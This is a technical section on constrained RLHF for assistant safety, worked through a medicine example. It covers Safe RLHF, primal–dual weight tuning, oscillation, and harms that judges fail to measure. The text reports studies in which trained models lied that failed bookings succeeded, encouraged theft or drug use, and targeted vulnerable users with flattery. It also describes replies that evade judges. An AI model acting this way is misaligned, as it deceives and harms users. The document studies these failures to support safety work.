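Suppose the reference model in version 1 of the medicine example gives each reply a third of the time, and β and the limit are both 0.2.

| Reply | exp((h − λc)/β) at λ = 0 | Share | exp((h − λc)/β) at λ = 1.18 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encourages her | 148.4 | 87% | 0.41 | 5% |
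| B: discusses the risks | 20.1 | 12% | 6.19 | 75% |
| C: declines | 1.6 | 1% | 1.65 | 20% |

With no weight on protection, the average cost is 0.90. To find the weight that meets the limit, write the condition as π(A) + 0.2π(B) = 0.2. The three shares sum to 1, so we can replace the right-hand side with 0.2π(A) + 0.2π(B) + 0.2π(C). B then cancels, leaving π(A) = π(C)/4. Putting in the formula gives

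exp(5 − 5λ) = exp(0.5)/4, so λ = (4.5 + ln 4)/5 ≈ 1.18

The average task reward falls from 0.94 to 0.52. A policy that always gave B would have the same average cost and a task reward of 0.6, so the KL penalty lowers the task reward by 0.08 here.

### The primal–dual loop

A language model can write far more replies than anyone could list, so training has to approach this policy gradually. The primal–dual loop, in which "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the weight, repeats three steps:

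1. Keep λ fixed and train the policy for a while on h − λc, minus the KL penalty.
2. Have the policy answer a sample of prompts, and average the protection costs of its replies.
3. Raise λ if the average is over the limit and lower it if there is slack, but never below 0.

With a step size α, the third step is

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(average cost − d))

The next table runs the loop on version 1 with α = 1, using the exact formula for the policy in each round.

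| Round | λ | A / B / C | Average cost | Change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 87% / 12% / 1% | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 28% / 62% / 10% | 0.41 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 14% / 71% / 14% | 0.29 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 10% / 73% / 16% | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Solution | 1.18 | 5% / 75% / 20% | 0.20 | 0 |

The loop moves λ in the right direction because of the bound D(λ) from the previous section, which is lowest at the right weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives its slope, which is d minus the average cost of the best policy at λ, so the third step always moves λ downhill. The paper also derives how quickly the cost responds. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of

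(variance of c among replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts)/β

A variance can't be negative, so a higher weight λ never increases the best policy's average cost, and the loop can't settle on a false minimum. At the solution in version 1, the variance is 0.04 and the average cost falls at a rate of 0.2 per unit of λ, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers the cost by about 0.02. With α = 1, each round removes about a fifth of the remaining error.

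### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this loop to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. The model gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts.

Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe and then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when the researchers asked for a single overall preference.

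The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model learns from the rankings which of two replies is worse, and learns from the labels to score unsafe replies above 0 and safe ones below. Without the labels, a developer could add any constant to every cost and fit the rankings just as well, so a limit on the average cost would have no fixed meaning. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

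For the policy, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. They updated the logarithm of the weight, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − d)

In the later rounds, α was 0.04. At that value, an average cost 3 units over the limit raises λ by 13% if λ is 1 but by only 1% if λ is 0.1, so a weight that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal feedback, uses the same rule.

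Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times. In each round, they collected new replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the loop. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts it still handled badly. They limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also compared the two models' replies to the same prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

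Each round also brought new data and new scoring models, so the loop alone doesn't account for the fall in harmful replies. The tests used single-turn conversations, with prompts from the 14 mixed categories of harm described earlier, so they can't show whether the loop reduces something like emotional dependence.

### Computing the weight before training

The loop is expensive because every change to the weight requires more training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, work out λ first and then train once. They use the fact that, with a KL penalty, D(λ) has an explicit formula:

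D(λ) = β·E_x[ln E_ref[exp((h − λc)/β)]] + λd

E_x averages over prompts, and E_ref averages over the reference model's replies to a prompt. The formula does not depend on the policy being trained, so a developer can have the reference model write a batch of replies, score them once, and use the same scores to test any weight or limit.

The researchers sampled 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from Alpaca-7B and scored them with Dai and colleagues' published reward and cost models. They expressed each limit as a required improvement over the reference model, with targets from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained the model once for each weight. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met the limits. Because the researchers used the same cost model to make the predictions and to check them, the results are good evidence that the optimisation works but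 no evidence that the scores track harm.

The method can miss good replies that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose one reply in a thousand beats all the others by 1.0 on h − λc. With β = 0.2, the exponential multiplies its share by about 148, so it would make up 13% of the best policy's replies. But a sample of 128 replies has an 88% chance of missing it, and the calculated weight would then not reflect it.

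### Training on comparisons alone

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the assistant itself. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces these three models to two. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the closed-form policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some score, the differences in that score can be calculated from the policy's probabilities. In version 1 at λ = 0, with a uniform reference model, the policy gives A 7.39 times as often as B, and β·ln 7.39 = 0.4, which is the difference in their task rewards. DPO can therefore adjust a policy until the differences it implies match people's comparisons, without training a reward model.

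The difficulty is that people compare replies for helpfulness and for harm separately, and nobody compares them on h − λc. Du and colleagues first train a model on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives them the differences in h. Then they train the assistant on the harm comparisons, using

difference in c = (difference in h − difference in h − λc)/λ

For A and B in version 1, the policy at λ = 1.18 implies a difference of −0.54 in h − λc. The difference in cost is then (0.40 + 0.54)/1.18 = 0.8, which matches the original table.

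They also tested on Alpaca-7B, with about 27,000 preference pairs from Dai and colleagues' project. Most of their runs kept the weight λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive run started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ for 20 training steps, which took less than an hour. It used a cost model that Dai and colleagues had already trained, so only the fixed-λ runs got the full benefit of needing one fewer model.

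On the test prompts from Dai and colleagues' dataset, the new method outperformed most of the alternatives but not the final Safe RLHF model. The responses were scored with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which may have favoured that project's own assistant, but GPT-4 also ranked the final Safe RLHF model first. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the new method scored best. It also needs much less memory. Most runs fitted on one 96 GB processor, whereas Safe RLHF reportedly used eight with 80 GB each.

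Agnihotri and colleagues also train directly on preferences in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*. They maximise one primary objective and set lower bounds on the others. A lower bound on a safety score has the same effect as an upper limit on a harm score, so the developer can state how much protection is enough instead of how much helpfulness it is worth.

### Oscillating weights and the last checkpoint

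The primal–dual loop can meet its limit on average without ever settling down. Suppose λ never reaches zero. Adding up the changes to λ over K rounds, starting from λ₁, gives

average cost over all rounds − d = (final λ − λ₁)/(αK)

As long as λ stays within some range, the right-hand side shrinks as K grows. The average over all checkpoints (saved versions of the model) therefore approaches the limit or falls below it, however much individual checkpoints vary.

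This is what happens in version 1 with a step size of 20, starting from λ = 1:

| Round | λ | A / B / C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% / 74% / 16% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0% / 64% / 36% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 45% / 49% / 7% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 7.40 | 0% / 1% / 99% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 0% / 28% / 72% | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 41% / 52% / 7% | 0.51 |

Over rounds 4 to 6, the average cost is 0.19, within the limit of 0.2. But if a developer releases the checkpoint from round 6, the assistant will encourage 41% of these users to stop their medicine. The policy is optimal for its weight in every round, so the only problem is the step size. Near the solution, any step size above 10 overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

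A developer can spot the problem by plotting λ and the average cost for each checkpoint. Both will swing, with λ peaking just after the cost does. A moving average of the cost, which Safe RLHF uses to adjust λ, can hide the swings because it mixes replies from several versions of the policy.

Du and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation. They prove that the task reward and the average cost approach their targets for a model drawn at random from all the checkpoints. A random draw from the last three rounds of the table would pick the round 6 checkpoint one time in three.

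Oscillation can also occur with small steps if the policy lags behind the weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which one player chooses x to raise xy and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size α at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps.

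Their remedy is to act on a prediction of the next excess cost. In their experiments, they replace the latest excess g with

2 × latest g − previous g

If the excess was 0.3 in the previous round and is 0.1 now, the ordinary rule raises the weight again. The optimistic rule uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is negative because the excess is falling quickly, so it starts to lower the weight. Li and colleagues prove that, with predictions for both the policy and the weight, the last checkpoint approaches the solution at a steady rate. For a neural network, the checkpoint gets only within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on the errors in each update.

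They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' data and scoring models. The optimistic version ended within the safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary loop ended with worse safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the ordinary loop unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times as high as in Safe RLHF, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.04 in Safe RLHF's later rounds. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates badly chosen settings, which is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned loop.

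### Choosing the weight when the model answers

A developer can also apply the weight without training the assistant. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which calculates λ from a small sample of the reference model's replies, much as Huang and colleagues do. For each prompt, the unchanged model then writes N replies, and the system returns the one with the highest h − λc, a selection step known as Best-of-N. If the limit changes, the developer only needs to recalculate λ.

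The researchers tested LARA on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails dataset. LARA calculated a weight of 0.6 for Llama. On 1,024 test prompts, a weight of 0 produced very harmful replies, while a weight of 2.0 made replies less helpful and only slightly safer. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-N with LARA's weight best balanced helpfulness and safety, but Safe RLHF did better.

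When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, the weight made almost no difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini was rating a single overall quality. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the weight mainly changed features that only the specialised models reward.

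The paper treats the calculated weight as exact for Best-of-N, but Best-of-N only approximates the closed-form policy, and its average cost depends on N. In version 1 at λ = 1.18, B scores highest, followed by C and then A. If the system draws two replies from a uniform reference model, it returns B 56% of the time, C 33% and A 11%. The average cost is then 0.22, which is over the limit. With four draws, it is 0.17. Developers therefore have to measure the cost at the N their product will use.

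The paper proves that the error in the calculated weight shrinks as the sample grows. But for scores between −1 and 1, weights up to 2, β = 0.2 and 128 replies per prompt, one term of the error bound exceeds 10²⁴. This is a worst case, and the errors in practice may be small, but a developer can't use the bound to decide how many replies to collect.

### Limits that no policy can meet

All these methods assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is also the condition for strong duality. Du and colleagues consider this reasonable because a model could refuse to answer harmful questions. But refusals can have a cost too, as they did for the psychiatrist who cared most about keeping the person engaged. Suppose the judge gives reply C a cost of 0.3 and the limit is 0.1. The least harmful reply is then B, with a cost of 0.2, so every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.1.

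The loop can't detect this, so it keeps raising λ by at least 0.1α every round. On a plot, λ climbs steadily while the average cost levels off above the limit and the task reward keeps falling. Many implementations cap λ, and Du and colleagues' adaptive run caps it at 10. A cap stops the climb but can also hide the problem, because the run then finishes normally with λ at its maximum and the average cost still above the limit.

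A developer who sets several limits can choose ones that a policy could meet separately but not all at once. For example, a strict privacy limit might stop the assistant from using what a user disclosed earlier, while a limit on poor replies to people at risk might require it to use those disclosures. The weights on the two limits would then rise together.

Before training, a developer can also use the sampled replies from which Huang and colleagues calculate λ to check whether the limit is achievable. The developer takes the lowest-cost reply to each prompt and averages these costs over all prompts. If the average is above the limit, no value of λ can meet the limit by favouring some of these replies over others. This doesn't prove that the limit is unachievable, because training may still discover better replies. The developer can add good examples to the earlier fine-tuning or reconsider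 the limit.

### Conflicting gradients

A score's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that score fastest. When the gradients for task reward and protection point in opposite directions, an update that raises one score lowers the other, and training may make little progress on either.

Suppose the policy in version 1 has one adjustable number per reply, and raising a reply's number makes that reply more likely. From an equal chance of each reply, the gradients for A, B and C are in proportion to

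task reward: (0.43, 0.03, −0.47)

lower protection cost: (−0.60, 0.20, 0.40)

The cosine of the angle between them is −0.92, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. One score pushes the policy towards A and the other towards C, but neither pushes it much towards B, the reply most people would want.

A common remedy is gradient surgery, which removes the part of one gradient that works against the other. Here it changes the task-reward gradient to (−0.04, 0.19, −0.15). The update then makes B more likely, mostly by making C less likely, and to a first approximation leaves the average cost unchanged.

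This works only because B is good in version 1. In version 2, where B is a vague discussion, the same calculation gives (0.02, −0.04, 0.02), which makes B less likely and moves the policy towards the lottery between encouragement and refusal. Gradient surgery finds changes that improve the average rewards, so it doesn't account for who gets the worst reply.

Opposing gradients are expected at the end of successful training, because no small change to a Pareto optimal policy can improve both scores. They are more worrying early on, or when they arise between unrelated prompts because those prompts share parameters. For instance, training against flattery might make answers about spreadsheets worse. Tracking each score separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this, even if the combined score stayed flat.

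### When a hand-set weight is good enough

With a KL penalty, each weight has a single best policy, so training with a fixed weight equal to the loop's final λ should lead to the same result. The loop's main advantage is finding that weight.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one score but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, some fixed weight should have matched it, so either the right weight wasn't among the seven or Safe RLHF's changing weight helped training. A finer search between 1 and 2 would help distinguish these explanations.

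Du and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They report that the adaptive run clearly improved on a fixed weight of 2. But on the same test set and scoring models, where higher scores are better, a fixed weight of 3 scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, while the adaptive run at their recommended limit of 1.495 scored −3.05 and −9.96. The adaptive run was also very sensitive to its limit. Loosening the limit to 1.5 raised helpfulness to −4.26.

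A hand-set weight is good enough when the limit is only a rough judgement and the cost changes slowly with the weight. In version 1 with β = 0.2, a weight of 1.0 gives an average cost of 0.25 and a weight of 1.4 gives 0.17. If the developer has no firm reason to prefer an average cost of 0.2 to 0.25 or 0.17, any weight from 1.0 to 1.4 will do. Before any training, the developer can check how quickly the cost changes by calculating it at several weights from one batch of scored replies.

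Setting the weight by hand is riskier when β is small, because the policy can then change abruptly with the weight, as it did in version 2 without a KL penalty.

The weight also goes out of date when the developer changes the judge, the mix of prompts or the reference model. If a new reference model in version 1 gave A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%, the weight that meets the limit would fall from 1.18 to 0.90. Keeping the old weight would meet the limit with some slack but lose about 0.03 of task reward. If a change raised the required weight instead, keeping the old one would break the limit.

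Searching by hand also becomes impractical with several requirements. Trying seven values for one weight takes seven training runs, but trying every combination of weights for privacy, self-harm, sycophancy and dependence would take 7⁴ = 2,401. The primal–dual loop can adjust all four weights in a single run if each requirement has its own cost score and limit.

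## Allowing for what the scores miss

The methods so far take the protection cost c as given, but every way of measuring it leaves something out. Split the true cost of a reply into two parts:

c = m + u

Here m is the part the judge measures and u is the part it misses. The developer wants a policy that does well on h − λc, but training can only maximise h − λm.

### A reply that the judge can't fault

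Suppose version 1 of the medicine example has a fourth reply, D, which warmly tells the user that she knows her own body and has clearly thought hard about this. D never endorses stopping the medicine, so a judge who checks for that finds nothing wrong, but the user may still take the praise as approval. Suppose also that D has a task reward of 0.9, a measured cost of 0 and an unmeasured cost of 0.5, and that the judge measures the full cost of A, B and C.

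D scores 0.9 at every weight λ. Reply A, which encourages her to stop, scores 1 − λ and beats D only if λ is below 0.1. B and C never beat D, so raising the weight can't keep D from having the highest score. With the true costs, D would score 0.9 − 0.59 = 0.31 at λ = 1.18, and B, the good discussion of the risks, would have the highest score, 0.364.

The primal–dual loop makes this problem worse. The next table repeats the earlier calculation, with β and the limit both at 0.2 and every available reply equally probable under the reference model.

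| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| λ that meets the limit | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| A / B / C / D | 5% / 75% / 20% / – | 18% / 11% / 1% / 70% |
| Average task reward | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Average measured cost | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average true cost | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Because D adds nothing to the measured cost, it leaves more room under the limit. The loop then lowers λ, which more than triples the share of A, the worst reply. The developer's charts would show a much more helpful assistant that still meets its limit. Fixing λ at 5 would nearly eliminate A but also raise D's share to 98%, for a true cost of 0.49.

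*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed rewards into three kinds: those that give the right goals the wrong importance, those that use the wrong measure for a goal, and those that measure the goal over too narrow a range. For an assistant, an example of the first would be a badly chosen λ, which tuning can fix. Tuning λ doesn't fix the other two, which would include using a thumbs-up to measure helpfulness and using a judge that reads one reply when the harm builds up over months.

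Training on a weighted sum of scores tends to favour the easier ones, as *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes. A better way of combining the scores could fix this, but no way of combining them can detect a harm that none of them measures.

### Weaker incentives for measured tasks

Economists have studied this problem in designing pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

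In the two-task version, the employer sees a noisy measure of effort on task 1 and nothing about task 2. The worker gets a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate p for measured performance. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

p = (V₁ − V₂·K₁₂/K₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. K₁₁ and K₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and K₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ².

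Suppose there is no noise and V₁, V₂, K₁₁ and K₂₂ are all 1. The best rate is then 1 − K₁₂. If the tasks don't compete, K₁₂ is 0 and the employer should pay the full value of the measured work. If K₁₂ is 0.5, the employer should pay half. When work on one task makes the other easier, K₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher than if the tasks didn't affect each other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a building contractor. They assume the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, and the contractor can move effort freely between tasks. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result also depends on people enjoying work up to a point, so that a contractor on a fixed wage still does some work and divides it as the client asks.

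An assistant earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so the formula can't give a number for it, but two of the assumptions have counterparts. Replies compete because their probabilities sum to 1, so D can become more likely only if other replies become less likely. The reference model corresponds to the work people do without a bonus, because a policy trained on no reward stays at the reference model. Weakening the reward therefore protects users only if the earlier fine-tuning produced an assistant that treats them well.

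The competition also disappears on prompts where the same reply is best on both scores, so rewarding helpfulness strongly does no harm there. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI training in general and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in that setting.

### Attributes left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine whose reward leaves out some of what a person cares about. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the person is better off when any of them rises. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. The machine's reward depends on only some of them, and the machine keeps increasing that reward as far as it can.

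Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score better.

One example of the model is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below 0. The total is 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, optimizing it may help at first, and the total reaches 20 if all four pass through 5. But optimization ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1.

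The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level. First, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

These assumptions fit assistants only partly:

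- Protection costs here run from 0 to 1, so the average can't get worse without end. The first theorem doesn't need unlimited harm, and it is the more relevant one.
- Helpfulness and protection compete only once the developer has used up the changes that improve both.
- The theorems describe where optimisation ends up, but a KL penalty and a fixed training budget stop it earlier. In the recommendation example, stopping early could leave everyone better off.

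The theorems therefore tell a developer which way to expect unmeasured protection to move under heavy training, but not how far it will move.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The machine can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard to arrange when nobody has listed them. Or the person can keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most, and limit how much the machine changes the world between updates. They prove that the second remedy steadily improves outcomes if the machine is efficient, meaning roughly that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. Without that assumption, switching the machine off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

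For an assistant, frequent updates mean short training runs with new labels in between, as in the three rounds of Safe RLHF. The developer pays for labelling each time, and someone has to notice that a new kind of harm has started to matter.

### Stopping each score where it stops helping

Constrained training can also prevent over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question.

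The researchers first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score, which rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They define each reward's proxy point as its value when the evaluation score peaked. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from the two separate proxy points. They attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards.

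The researchers then trained models to reach both proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model. In the best version, each reward had a multiplier that rose when the reward was below its proxy point and could turn negative when the reward was above it, so that training pushed the reward back down. This version did better than training on a fixed weighted sum with the best weights from ten runs, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% below or above the proxy points gave worse results, so stopping too early also hurt performance.

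The evaluation score averaged other automatic measures of text quality and included no human ratings. The experiment therefore shows that stopping points work when the developer has a better measure for finding them. In the medicine example, an evaluation score that also left out u would keep rising as D became dominant, so no proxy point would appear.

### What training on user feedback produced

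In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the reward is the user's approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to earn approval in harmful ways. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. It left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

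In a setting that resembled therapy, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, and appropriate advice to everyone else. The descriptions hinted that gameable users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints. If each harmful reply counted as 1 and every other reply as 0, the average would be 0.02, far below the limit of 0.2 in the medicine example.

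The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out training conversations that it judged harmful, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. As with reply D, penalising the harm that the judge could recognise moved training towards harm that it could not. Mixing in standard safety data barely changed the model's behaviour in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

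The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and target vulnerable people, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training. Williams and colleagues call the rating rule in the risky-choice setting unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result still matters because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies.

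Two studies have found similar behaviour in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages. These were extreme cases, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who had used chatbots for emotional support called them a "yes-man", and those who recognised the flattery still felt drawn in by it. Neither study can show which training signal produced the behaviour.

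### Safety margins

The simplest margin is a stricter limit. If the developer thinks the judge may miss up to 0.1 on average, they can aim for a measured cost of 0.1 instead of 0.2. In the example with D, this lowers the true cost only from 0.55 to 0.50. The stricter limit mostly removes A, and D's share rises from 70% to 80% because D has no measured cost.

A better margin depends on how uncertain the judge is about each reply. The developer could estimate the uncertainty s from the spread between several judges, and train on

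h − λ(m + k·s)

where k sets the size of the margin. Suppose s is 0.4 for D, 0.1 for B and 0 for A and C. At λ = 1.18, the totals are as follows (A stays at −0.18 throughout):

| k | B | C | D | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.90 | D |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.43 | D |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.04 | B |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.52 | C |

A small margin leaves D in place, and a large one makes the assistant decline to discuss the medicine. Only values of k between about 1.5 and 2.2 lead to the good discussion. The refusal looks safest here because judges have little to disagree about in it. A developer who also counted the harm a refusal can do would have a wider range of k to choose from.

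*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of a margin. Its method trains a policy against the worst scoring function within a fixed distance of the estimated one. If the error on any reply can be anything up to 0.1, the worst case adds 0.1 to every cost. This is the same as lowering the limit by 0.1, which barely affected D. The method can change which reply comes out ahead only if it allows larger errors for some replies than for others. The researchers tested it on a very small model, Pythia-70m, with data from the Safe RLHF project. Training converged as their theory predicts, but that doesn't show that the method protects users when the scores are wrong.

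All these margins fail if the judges all miss the same problem. If every judge gives D a cost of 0, the spread between their scores is 0, and so is the margin. Judges that work in different ways help more than extra copies of the same judge. For instance, if a randomised trial shows that people read warm neutrality as approval, the developer can widen the margin for such replies even though the automated judges agree about them.

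### Weaker optimisation

A developer can also weaken the optimisation by raising β. Suppose fine-tuning on good examples produces a reference model that gives B 80% of the time, C 10%, and A and D 5% each. The next table shows how reinforcement learning at λ = 1.18 changes this model.

| Training | Share of B | Share of D | Average h − λm | Average h − λc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
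| β = 1 | 81% | 9% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.3 | 70% | 26% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.1 | 7% | 93% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The measured total in the fourth column keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker. The true total in the last column rises a little while training removes A and C, then falls as D replaces B. If training stops early, at β = 1, the assistant still encourages 3% of users to stop their medicine, compared with almost none at β = 0.1. The developer can't find the best β from these scores, because the true total depends on a harm that nobody has measured.

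A KL penalty offers less protection against large scoring errors. *Multi-Reward Hacking* cites a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, whose title states that the penalty does not mitigate "heavy-tailed" errors, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough to ignore. By a rough calculation, raising a reply's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.2, the extra reward outweighs the penalty if the judge overrates the reply by more than about 1.6. Capping the scores at 1 rules out errors of that size, though smaller ones like D's remain.

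Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer could similarly train hard on code and spreadsheets, where a program can check the result, and more gently on personal conversations. The separation is incomplete if one model does both jobs, because habits it learns in one may carry over to the other.

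### Scores held back from training

A developer can use a score held back from training to detect when the training scores have stopped tracking protection. The held-back score might come from clinicians' labels or a judge with a different design, and the developer would compute it at each checkpoint. If the training scores improve while the held-back score gets worse, it is time to stop training. Moskovitz and colleagues used their evaluation score this way.

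Holding back a score leaves some of the best information out of training. The developer may also be tempted to use the score for more and more decisions, and each use makes it less independent. If ten checkpoints were equally good and the developer picked the one with the best held-back score, that score would overstate the checkpoint's quality by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The developer would then need fresh data to judge that checkpoint. Moskovitz and colleagues also built a version of their method that takes less computing time because it uses the evaluation score to adjust the proxy points during a single run. The evaluation score then guides training, so it can no longer serve as an independent check.

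### Leaving out approval and engagement

Since flattery raises approval, a developer can keep thumbs-up ratings, session length and return visits out of the reward. One reason to consider this is that OpenAI used thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's wellbeing, gives the more general reason that models learn to treat endorsement as part of empathy when the labels reward affirmation.

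Rewarding engagement has a further problem, because coming back is at best a means to being helped. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which an agent earns a small reward for reaching an intermediate step and a much larger one for reaching the real goal. After reaching the goal, however, it must wait a long time before it can earn anything again. The policy with the highest average reward therefore stays at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, an assistant that earned a little reward for every return visit could earn more by prolonging a user's problem than by solving it.

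Removing approval from the task reward lowers D's score but may still leave it ahead of B. Suppose D's task reward falls from 0.9 to 0.4 once the scorer ignores how pleased the user would be, while B's stays at 0.6. B now scores higher overall if λ is below 1. At λ = 1.18, D still leads by 0.40 to 0.36, because B's score includes a penalty for its measured harm, while D's harm goes unmeasured.

Replacing users' ratings with those of paid raters or AI judges is also only a partial solution. Williams and colleagues expect training to exploit their weaknesses too. But the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can't target one person's weaknesses as it did with the gameable users.

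Users' ratings also contain information. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, or that the assistant refused a reasonable request. The developer can keep much of this information by using ratings to choose which conversations to inspect, without using the ratings as reward. The developer can also collect ratings after users have seen the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did in their simulated shop, although that takes longer and fewer people will answer.

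### Limits on influencing what users want

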